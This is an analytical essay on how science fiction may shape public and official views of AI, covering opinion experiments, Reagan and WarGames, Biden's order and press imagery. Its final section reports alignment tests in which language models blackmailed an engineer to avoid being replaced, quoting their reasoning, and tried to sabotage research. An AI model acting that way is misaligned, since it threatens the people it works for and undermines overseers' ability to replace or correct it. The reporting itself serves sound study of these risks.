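It is hard to tell from surveys whether films change people or people choose films that suit them, but experimenters can choose at random who is exposed to a story. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, used this method to study American opinion on autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using popular culture to frighten the public.

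### Why the killer robot experiment answered both yes and no

Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and summarised the results on the political science website Good Authority. They tested whether the label "killer robots" made people more hostile to autonomous weapons. They also asked which hit films and series people had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on the weapons and half answered it afterwards, so only the first half had just been reminded of the films when they gave their views.

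Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had already found that support for a ban campaign stayed the same whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign against fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that the weapons scare people whatever they are called.

Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and that their opposition was stronger when the film questions came first. They found this only among the most avid viewers, not in the general public.

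The link between viewing and opposition is a correlation, because the films people watched were not assigned to them. The order of the questions was random, so the extra opposition after a reminder is experimental evidence about the effect of being reminded of films, not of watching them. A fan who ticked 20 titles also had a longer reminder than someone who ticked two.

An average can hide an effect on a small group, but results from a small group are also less reliable. If one person in ten is a fan and the reminder raises opposition by 20 percentage points only among fans, average opposition would rise by just 2 points. The margin of error for comparing two halves of 500 people each is about 6 points. For comparing only the fans, about 50 in each half, it is about 20 points. Other researchers would need to repeat a result like this before anyone relied on it.

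When Young and Carpenter let people explain their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical objections to letting a machine decide whom to kill. Opposition to autonomous weapons may also be less fixed than it looks, since *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that support in American experiments varies with context. If so, facts about how a weapon would operate may influence people more than phrases taken from films.

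### Stories about friendly robots

In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel studied the "uncanny valley", the idea that people like robots more as they become more human, until they are almost human and suddenly seem creepy. Before 75 people met Telenoid, a humanlike robot, some read a short story, some read a factual leaflet and the rest read nothing.

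According to OnFiction (2015), a blog on the psychology of fiction, people who had read the story found Telenoid more appealing and less eerie than the other two groups did. Here science fiction made people more comfortable with a machine, whereas commentators usually say it does the opposite. The story gave an odd-looking object a purpose and a setting, which the leaflet apparently did less well.

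In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two whole films. *Robot and Frank* (2012) is about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his service robot, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012) is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Both films were little known, and the researchers excluded six people who had seen or heard of one of them. The remaining 56 participants, whose average age was 21, answered questions straight after the film and again about 16 days later.

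Students who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a service robot for the elderly would do. The difference was 1.00 on a five-point scale straight after the film and 0.97 two weeks later. But they were only 0.16 points more willing to use such a robot at first and 0.12 points more willing later, differences that could easily be due to chance.

Appel and colleagues nonetheless report an indirect effect on willingness. The film gave people a clearer idea of the robot, people with a clearer idea felt it fitted better with their principles, and those people were more willing to use one. However, students were randomly assigned only to see the film or not, so those who felt that robots suited them may have differed in other ways. Some probably liked robots already and so answered favourably about both fit and willingness. The secure finding is that a film can teach people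 what a machine is for while leaving them undecided about wanting it.

The study also counts slightly against the theory of narrative transportation. Both films scored about 5.2 out of 7 for how much they absorbed viewers, and the results did not depend on how absorbed a viewer was. But 56 people are too few to detect anything except a strong pattern. With groups of this size, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about three quarters of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people vary) or more.

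Viewers may also guard against taking science fiction as fact. Appel and colleagues describe an experiment by Rapp and others in which people used information from a story to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the story had a fantastical setting than when it had an ordinary one. Viewers might therefore learn less from a film about a superintelligence than from a realistic drama, although they also know fewer facts about superintelligence that could correct what the film shows.

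Neither robot experiment featured a machine that turns against people. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film in which technology punishes human arrogance might have had a more negative effect. *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* reports that videos and short texts about friendly service robots reduced negative attitudes by 0.41 standard deviations. A hostile robot may not have an equal and opposite effect, because audiences have already seen so many of them.

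### Warnings presented as fact

Researchers have tested frightening messages about AI much more thoroughly in non-fiction than in fiction. In May 2024, an American team gave people a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version promised better health care, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other warned of serious errors, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

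On a seven-point scale, the warning lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on daily life by 0.80 points, while the favourable article raised them by 0.40. The warning also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The researchers removed readers who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not apply this rule to the control group. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient than the controls. This cannot easily explain the 1.20-point gap between the two articles, because the rule applied to both groups of readers.

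Length and detail seem to matter. In an earlier American experiment, the warning was a single sentence stating that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for AI was 55 per cent among people who read it, 59 per cent among those who read a hopeful sentence and 58 per cent among those who read neither. The team also used pictures, some of scary AIs from films, but still changed opinion only modestly.

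The mock article described mostly everyday harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested warnings much closer to film plots. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

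Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would be expected to appear supported even if the headlines had no effect.

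The increase is small but fairly consistent. Its meaning is less clear, because the question asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" a catastrophe. Someone could raise their answer because a disaster now seemed possible, without expecting one. People in every group of the third experiment still thought present harms more likely than existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues from message tests with 1,063 people that concern rises when a warning is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical reason to find the most effective message, and the paper advises against relying on extinction.

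Films also give machines human feelings, and critics have long feared that similarly human-like language about AI misleads people. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages to read about language models or recommendation systems. Where some read that nobody understood how the models "think", others read that nobody understood the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to most answers, including those about humans losing control. But a few verbs in an explanatory article are far milder than Agent Smith's disgust for humanity in *The Matrix*, so a machine with a human personality could still affect an audience.

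Another 97 people in the same study read unedited articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively, with overwhelming evidence for the change, and had less confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for loss of control, the subject closest to the films.

Hou and colleagues compared these 97 people's answers before and after reading, without a separate control group. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result fairly convincing. The questions about safety testing and loss of control changed between the two surveys, which could explain some of the movement, or lack of it, in those answers.

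Hou and colleagues also report that people described a chatbot in more human terms after reading the warnings. If true, this would mean that even a factual warning encourages people to imagine a person inside the machine. They call the evidence strong, but the figure they give for it, 2.671, is lower than the 2.893 they call weak evidence elsewhere. One of the labels or figures is presumably wrong.

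### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event when asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

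The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the change, because people chose from ranges such as 40–60 per cent and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. An argument probably has more effect on people hearing it for the first time, and the same may be true of a film.

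Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they cannot show how much of the change came from the arguments. People who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and started out far more worried than the AI researchers in a 2023 survey, whose median answer to a similar question was 5 per cent.

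Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took that survey was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Soares was the speaker and also co-wrote the study, so an independent repetition would be useful, though he and Kestin state most of these weaknesses themselves.

### Expecting a caring or a manipulative chatbot

A story might also affect people by changing what they expect from a real system. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested the effect of expectations by having 300 people try a chatbot as a mental health companion, as described in Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*. They told one group that the program had no motives, another that its makers had trained it to be empathetic, and a third that it was manipulative and would be nice only to sell a service. The description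 each person heard was unrelated to the program they used.

After talking with a chatbot for 10 to 30 minutes, most people in each group reported the kind of experience the researchers had led them to expect. People who expected a caring chatbot also wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly, while messages on both sides were more negative when people expected manipulation.

The description had this effect on participants who used GPT-3, an early language model, but not on the half who used ELIZA, a much older kind of chatbot that follows simple rules. The difference suggests that the effect depends on a system that adapts to its user, because expectations that only changed people's judgement should have changed their view of ELIZA too. However, ELIZA may have been too crude for anybody to find it caring.

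A person who has learned from films to distrust AI might therefore be hostile to a chatbot, receive colder answers and take them as confirmation. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, believes people's ideas about AI come from films, and credits his own optimism to *Doraemon*, a cartoon about a helpful robot cat. But the experiment did not test that belief. A researcher made a factual claim to participants about the program in front of them, which is more direct than anything a viewer gets from *The Terminator*.

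### What these results leave open

The treatments in most of these studies were far shorter than a film, and most of the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. An immediate measurement can catch a passing mood, and it can also miss an effect that grows. Appel and colleagues cite an earlier paper on such growth by Appel and Tobias Richter, *Persuasive effects of fictional narratives increase over time*. People may at first discount a claim because it came from a story, and later remember the claim but forget where it came from.

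A more serious problem is that nearly everyone has met these stories before the experiment. Suppose that 10 per cent of people would expect a machine uprising if such films did not exist, that seeing one film raises this to 30 per cent, and that further films add nothing. If 90 per cent of participants have already seen one, 28 per cent of the control group will expect an uprising, compared with 30 per cent of the group that watches a film. The experimenter would find an effect of 2 points, even though films had already raised the figure by 18. The weak results for reminders and labels are therefore compatible with films having had a large influence in the past, but they are not evidence of it.

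Attitudes to robots are also a poor proxy for attitudes to superintelligence. A student might welcome a robot into a nursing home and still fear a system that outthinks everybody, and someone might oppose autonomous weapons only because they could hit the wrong target. A story about one machine can affect beliefs about others only if people generalise from it. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) tested this with descriptions of a single assistant's behaviour at work and concluded, as its subtitle puts it, that "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One". But that assistant was a chatbot in an ordinary workplace, and people may find it easier to treat Skynet as an exception.

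### A decisive experiment

A better experiment would randomly assign people to versions of a full-length film that vary the machine's motive but keep the danger the same. A studio could make one unfamiliar film with two soundtracks. In one, the computer attacks people because it despises them. In the other, it carries out the same attack because they are in the way of a dull goal. Comparing *Avengers: Age of Ultron* with *WarGames* would not isolate the effect of motive, because the two films differ in almost everything else as well. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) varied matched sets of facts about an invented assistant called Corion, which applied the same principle as the two soundtracks on a small scale.

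| Group | Film | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile machine | The computer despises people and attacks them | Shows the effect of the usual villain |
| Indifferent machine | The same attack, in pursuit of a dull goal | Isolates the effect of the motive |
| Harmless machine | A story about a helpful AI | Shows the effect of thinking about AI for two hours |
| No machine | An equally tense thriller with a human villain | Shows the effect of a frightening film |

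Researchers should invite people to a general social science study, as in the Corion study, so that science fiction fans are not especially likely to sign up. They should ask about AI a week or more before the film, among questions on other subjects, and record which films about machines each person has already seen. People who have seen very few would be especially valuable. Participants should watch alone, because people in an audience influence one another. Appel and colleagues instead screened their films to groups of 5 to 18.

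The most important question would be open-ended: "If an advanced AI harmed people, why would it do so?" Participants would answer it before rating how likely such harm is, how soon it might come and how worried they are, so that the researchers would not suggest a motive first. Two readers who did not know which film each person had seen would sort the answers into categories such as hatred, a badly chosen goal, indifference and misuse by people.

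*The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment with personalised stories about policy risks, offers a guide to sample size. It aimed for 300 people in each group, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. A change that large would move a person with a median level of worry to about the 59th percentile. With groups of the same size, researchers would have an almost 90 per cent chance of detecting a change if the hostile film raised the share of people who named hatred from 15 to 25 per cent.

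The follow-up should come after about eight weeks, and some people would not return. Brewer and colleagues lost 38 per cent of their respondents over six months. To allow for a loss that large, the researchers would need to recruit about 480 people per group, or some 1,900 in total. This would be expensive, and Appel and colleagues found it hard to recruit even 65 students for a two-hour session and a later questionnaire.

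If the hostile group still named hatred more often than the indifferent group after eight weeks, people would have learned that motive from the film. If both groups were more worried than the other two but gave the same reasons as each other, their worry would have come from the danger in the film rather than the villain's personality. If the difference had disappeared by then, that would suggest the film had only changed people's mood for a while or reminded them of ideas they already had. If the groups never differed, the result would rule out a large effect of one more film on people who have already seen several, because the margin of error would be about 0.16 standard deviations.

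## Documented cases of officials, journalists and researchers using the films

Experiments measure how a story changes viewers on average, but a film might also matter because one powerful person saw it. Reporters have suggested this about two American presidents, Ronald Reagan and Joe Biden, who each watched a film about a dangerous computer and later signed an order on a related subject. The evidence that the film contributed to the order is much stronger for Reagan.

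### Reagan and *WarGames*

Lawrence Lasker, who co-wrote *WarGames*, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he recalls phoning Nancy Reagan's office to arrange a screening at Camp David, the presidential retreat. The Reagans watched the film there with a few staff members on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened.

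Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room, remembers that everyone was quiet when the film ended until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor replied that it could and that he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which the young hero uses the ring from a drinks can to work a payphone.

The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear missiles and arms talks. Kaplan (2016) describes in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* how Reagan put down his index cards and retold the plot in detail, while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether somebody could really break into its most sensitive computers. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse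 than you think".

Vessey's staff had put Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who used to work for the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he reasoned that those countries could one day do the same to the United States. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, the question set off a string of memos, working groups and studies. They ended in National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a policy on protecting computers and telecommunications, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

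Government files from the time give a less dramatic account of how the directive began. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is an early draft, with a CIA official's covering note dated 7 September. The official reports that a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, almost 12 weeks after Reagan's question. The official adds that including computers significantly changed the policy's scope, and that the NSA's new role was controversial.

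Neither the note nor the draft mentions *WarGames*, but officials drafting a security policy had little reason to record that a film had prompted it. The files fit Kaplan's account, because computers were the new element and Reagan had asked about computers, but it is also possible that officials were just updating a six-year-old policy and would have added computers anyway.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
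|---|---|---|
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches the film | Weinberg's and Lasker's recollections |
| 8 June 1983 | Reagan retells the plot and questions Vessey | Kaplan, from interviews and Reagan Library documents |
| About a week later | Vessey answers | Kaplan, from the same material |
| 29 August 1983 | A group meets to rewrite the 1977 policy | The CIA official's note, written nine days later |
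| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 | The directive itself |

The weakest link is between Vessey's answer and the August meeting, because the official's note does not connect them. Some of the earlier links also depend on memory. *On June 3, 1983, "WarGames" premiered*, a forum thread by mahatmakanejeeves (2023), reposts a short history of the anecdote. According to this history, Lou Cannon's 1991 biography of Reagan already included the retelling of the plot, and Kaplan added the question to Vessey in 2016. If so, the question, which is the most important part of the story, was first published 33 years after the event. It also closely resembles the question that Weinberg attributes to Nancy Reagan. Both Reagans may have asked it, since it is an obvious question, or people's memories may have merged.

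Weinberg described a different effect in The Washington Times (2018), writing that the film reinforced Reagan's existing fear of accidental nuclear war. He did not mention computer security. He called it the only one of the hundreds of films they watched together that he knew to have influenced Reagan's thinking in office. But he told MEL Magazine that films did not shape Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union.

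Reagan recorded his reaction to another film, *The Day After*, on the day he watched it. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) wrote that the television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas "left me greatly depressed". This is better evidence of a film's effect on him than any colleague's recollection decades later, although it describes a mood and not a decision.

*WarGames* also owed its realism to Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who had warned in a 1967 paper that outsiders could break into networked computers. When Lasker and his co-writer asked whether their hero could reach a defence computer by telephone, Ware told them that officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. Ware was also a friend of Latham's, so Reagan's question went to people who already knew the answer. The film's most likely contribution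 was prompting Reagan to ask it, which Ware's paper had not done in 16 years.

The directive made the NSA responsible for the security of private as well as government computers, and Congress soon passed a law to override it. Kaplan writes that the subject then disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that members of Congress also watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking. They evidently found the film a useful picture of the threat, but they might well have passed the laws without it.

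New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls *WarGames* one of the best examples of science fiction influencing policy. That is reasonable for computer security. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who partly inspired the film's hero, believes it also led both superpowers to put more people in charge of their nuclear weapons, but the Reagan administration's directive does not support him. A fuller draft of it, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, sets up committees and assigns responsibility for security standards and encryption, but has no provisions about launching missiles.

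The film shows two dangers, a teenager who breaks into a computer and a computer that can start a war. Reagan's question to Vessey and the directive dealt only with the break-in. The best documented case of a film about a dangerous machine influencing policy therefore concerned computer security, not a machine that judges people or even one that acts on its own.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

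On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order requiring leading AI developers to share the results of safety tests with the government. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report published that day, mentioned that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is the Entity, an AI that seizes nuclear arsenals in the 2025 sequel. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

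Reed's remark implies that Biden was worried before he saw the film, and the rest of the report supports this. His cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that a program could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. In June, before the film opened, he told campaigners at a meeting about AI in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. Boak and O'Brien link the order's measures on labelling AI-generated content to the fake images and voices, and don't link any of its measures to the film.

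Other journalists strengthened the claim without new evidence. Two days later, Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, and quoted the same remark by Reed. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, contradicted Reed, who had described Biden as already taking AI seriously.

Reed was recalling the viewing after only a few months, so he is a better witness to it than people who recalled 1983 decades later. But he was talking to reporters about an order that the White House wanted to publicise, and a story about a Tom Cruise film was likely to attract coverage. He also did not describe anything that Biden asked or ordered because of the film. Reagan at least asked a question after seeing his film and received an answer before the policy followed.

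### *The Terminator* in the press

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks, has complained about journalists' use of the films. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its programme on the future, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, apparently published in 2024, that when the institute began to speak publicly about the dangers of AI, every article on its work "had a Terminator in it". She was looking back over as much as a decade, and "every" is probably an exaggeration.

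An observation from nearer the time supports Javorsky. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy-makers from the Sapience Project, a London think tank, Eden (2016) noted a trend for articles on AI to show Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face. But Eden and Javorsky both wanted the press to take the risk more seriously, and neither counted the pictures. A useful count would also have to record what each article argued, because an editor can put a picture of a killer robot above a text explaining that real AI will be nothing like it.

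Such a picture is good evidence that an editor expected readers to recognise the Terminator, but much weaker evidence of what readers came to believe. Scientific American nonetheless states that entertainment strongly shapes people's perceptions of AI, citing a University of Texas at Austin survey. That survey, evidently the one by Nader and colleagues, found no significant link between relying on entertainment and believing in an AI takeover.

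By September 2026, journalists, including those on NPR's film segment, were still using *The Terminator*, but they no longer had to make the comparison themselves, because Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, had made it in his own warning. An editor who illustrated that warning with a robot skull would have been following Coxon's lead, whereas Javorsky had complained that the press imposed such an image on people who did not want it.

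### Mistaking fiction for evidence

Eden mainly objects to critics who attack film plots instead of researchers' arguments. He writes that most serious authors explicitly reject the idea of a robot uprising and worry about indifferent machines, not malevolent ones. Some critics, he says, have even attributed film plots to authors who had carefully distanced themselves from those plots. Such critics can show that Skynet is absurd without addressing Bostrom's argument.

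Eden's two examples of this misattribution are articles from *The Guardian* in 2014 and the technology site Ars Technica in 2015. They show that journalists made the mistake, but not that it was common among researchers. Eden also wrote his report to defend the debate about AI risk as legitimate, so he had a reason to emphasise its opponents' worst arguments.

His report also mentions better objections. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that progress is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but sees no reason to think its arrival would matter more than earlier steps in the growth of complexity. Others regard the idea as religious. Chaisson's objection in particular doesn't depend on anything in a film, so researchers who worry about AI cannot answer it by criticizing Hollywood.

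Yudkowsky, who shares the worry, had warned against the opposite mistake in a 2007 essay. He called it "generalization from fictional evidence", which means treating events in a story as evidence about the real world. Screenwriters choose events because they make a good plot. Viewers may know this and still start from *The Terminator* when they think about AI, then adjust too little.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent. If studios would have made *The Terminator* whether or not a takeover was coming, the film is equally likely to exist in either case, so the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. For the same reason, a warning's resemblance to the film does not justify lowering the estimate to 5 per cent. People who say "that's just science fiction" mistakenly treat that resemblance as evidence against the warning.

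The rule has exceptions, because some writers consult experts. Ware's advice made the telephone connection in *WarGames* realistic, so a viewer who concluded from the film that defence computers were vulnerable would have been right. But viewers can't tell from the film which parts came from Ware. Lasker visited the real air defence command centre and found it much less exciting than the one on screen.

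If Kaplan's account is right, Reagan dealt with this problem sensibly. He asked somebody who could find out whether the film was accurate, rather than assuming it was or dismissing it as entertainment. Yudkowsky's rule permits using a story this way, as a source of questions. Eden uses fiction similarly. He credits some science fiction with contributing greatly to the understanding of AI's risks, and regrets that killer robots have overshadowed the subtler machines of *2001* and *Ex Machina*. He also notes that scientists, including Stephen Hawking, have used films to explain their points.

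### Whether the films have helped

David Kirby, who studies scientists' work as film advisers, told MEL Magazine that scientists help put frightening but preventable futures on screen in the hope that the public will support action against them. He calls this the "WarGames Effect". The advisers on the 1998 films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, both about objects on course to hit the Earth, wanted to reduce the "giggle factor", people's tendency to laugh at the danger. Kirby believes the films made people take it more seriously and helped bring about public hearings.

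Some of the lawmakers who heard Reagan describe *WarGames* in 1983 found it funny. Latham's answer made the government take the subject seriously, and he could give it within a week because the NSA was already doing to others what Reagan feared. A president who asked today whether something like *The Terminator* could happen would get conflicting answers. Yudkowsky would warn of extinction, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reject much of the premise. A film might still prompt the question but would be less likely to lead to a policy.

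Well-known cases also make films seem to influence officials more often than they do, because people don't write oral histories of screenings that changed nothing. By Weinberg's count, one film out of hundreds affected Reagan's thinking. The harm films do may be even harder to document. If an official ignores a sound warning because it reminds him of a film, there is no directive to cite, and he may not realise why he found the warning silly.

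The only evidence that the films helped warnings about AI takeover is one ambiguous remark about Biden, while most of the evidence that they did harm comes from complaints by people whose warnings had been dismissed. Those complaints are credible, since Huang was still calling such warnings a "science fiction narrative" in 2026. But he also sells the chips that AI companies use, and he might have dismissed the warnings with a different label if the films had never existed.

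### Paying for different stories

The Future of Life Institute has responded to the films by sponsoring other fiction. In its Worldbuilding Competition, it asks teams from several disciplines to imagine futures with friendly AI. In one entry, a central AI distributes goods fairly, and in another, AI systems involved in government argue for peace. The institute was also preparing a free course on imagining such worlds, and maps of possible futures for artists to turn into stories.

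It worked with Hollywood, Health & Society and other organisations to set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest for television scripts that show fair uses of AI. The first contest took place in 2022. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves everybody equally and the first murder in a generation disturbs the residents. In another script, AI has moved heavy industry off the Earth and the land is recovering.

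Javorsky defends these projects by arguing that people cannot steer towards a good future they have never imagined. This is a sensible reason to write such stories, but Yudkowsky's rule applies to them as much as to *The Terminator*. A script about a fair and peaceful town is not evidence that AI will produce one. The need for such stories may also be smaller than their supporters think. Pat Pataranutaporn, the MIT researcher who credits *Doraemon* for his optimism, asks in the same article why people "always imagine science fiction to be a dystopia", but Maynard classed only about a third of his AI films as dystopian.

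A script also has little influence until somebody films it and people watch it. The winning entry suggests this may be hard, because its author had to add a murder to a utopia to create a plot. Studios that prefer to repeat earlier successes have more reason to finance another film about a killer machine.

The projects also leave out the machine that technical writers worry about most, one that might do great harm without any ill will. Javorsky says that people imagine AI with a "Machiavellian soul", whereas real systems have no malevolence. The prize-winning scripts and imagined worlds that Scientific American describes replace the malevolent machine with a helpful one, so a viewer could enjoy all of them without learning about this danger. *WarGames* conveyed that danger to a large audience in 1983, and a contest for stories about indifferent machines would address Javorsky's complaint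 more directly.

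## Whether AI models learn hostile behaviour from stories

Language models weaken Yudkowsky's argument that a computer program would have no reason to share Agent Smith's disgust for humanity. They learn by predicting human writing, which includes a great deal about Smith, Skynet and HAL. If a model imitates these characters, a human-like villain could result from its training and not only from a writer's error.

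Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers train it to act as an assistant with a particular character. Some researchers suspect that if most AI systems described in the pretraining text behave badly, the assistant will be more inclined to behave badly too. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

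### The blackmail test of 2025

In May 2025, Fortune (2025) described a test that Anthropic had run on its new model, Claude Opus 4. The testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

Anthropic then tested 16 leading models from different companies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent. The testers had deliberately supplied a goal, a threat and the means of blackmail, and Anthropic says it has not seen the behaviour in ordinary use.

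The models' written reasoning shows no contempt for people. In a typical example that Anthropic published, a model with the goal of serving American interests wrote that being decommissioned "would permanently end that capability", and that the affair gave it leverage. Omohundro and Bostrom derived this kind of motive from goals alone.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that such behaviour can be a side effect of training a system to pursue goals competently. It also objects that the researchers deliberately removed every ethically acceptable way out, but the model could always have accepted its replacement, and retrained versions did.

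Goal pursuit and imitation are hard to tell apart here. HAL also justifies its killings by its mission, so a model that copied HAL would give much the same reasons as one that had worked them out for itself. A model could also have learned the argument from Bostrom, whose work is available and widely discussed online.

### Anthropic's explanation

On 8 May 2026, Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which considers three possible explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, training in other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining.

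They concluded that the gap between the safety training and the blackmail test was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas the test let the model use tools and act on its own. A shorter public version, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, describes a reduced form of post-training on a smaller model, during which misaligned behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. In that model, post-training failed to remove the behaviour but did not create it, which is good evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining.

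Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a test that gave it the chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, but it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude. They suggest that the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and, without its trained character, plays an AI the way its pretraining leads it to expect an AI to behave.

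To change those expectations, they used a model to write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. None of the stories was written with blackmail in mind. Pretrained models trained on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories misbehaved significantly less in the tests. Training on a larger collection of favourable stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

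That fall doesn't show how much the stories contributed, because the collection mixed them with other documents. In a separate comparison that gives a better estimate, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although it also gave the model more text to train on. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and described how a character managed self-criticism or stayed calm. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether this psychological content matters, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work.

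The experiments therefore show that good stories can improve a model's behaviour in situations the stories do not describe, but not that bad stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without revealing the cause. Another of Anthropic's remedies contained no fictional machines, only conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples modelled closely on the tests, which had cut misaligned behaviour from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. This does not mean that the model blackmailed people because it had read too little good advice.

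The claim about science fiction is based on one sentence in the technical account: the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories". Kutasov and colleagues did not remove science fiction from the training text or compare its influence with that of news reports, forum posts or research papers. The model might also have learned from stories about human blackmailers, who are far more common in fiction than blackmailing computers.

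Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. This does not settle the cause either, because the company changed several parts of its training at once. Newer models may also have read about the test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their experiments by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the test.

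### How the press reported it

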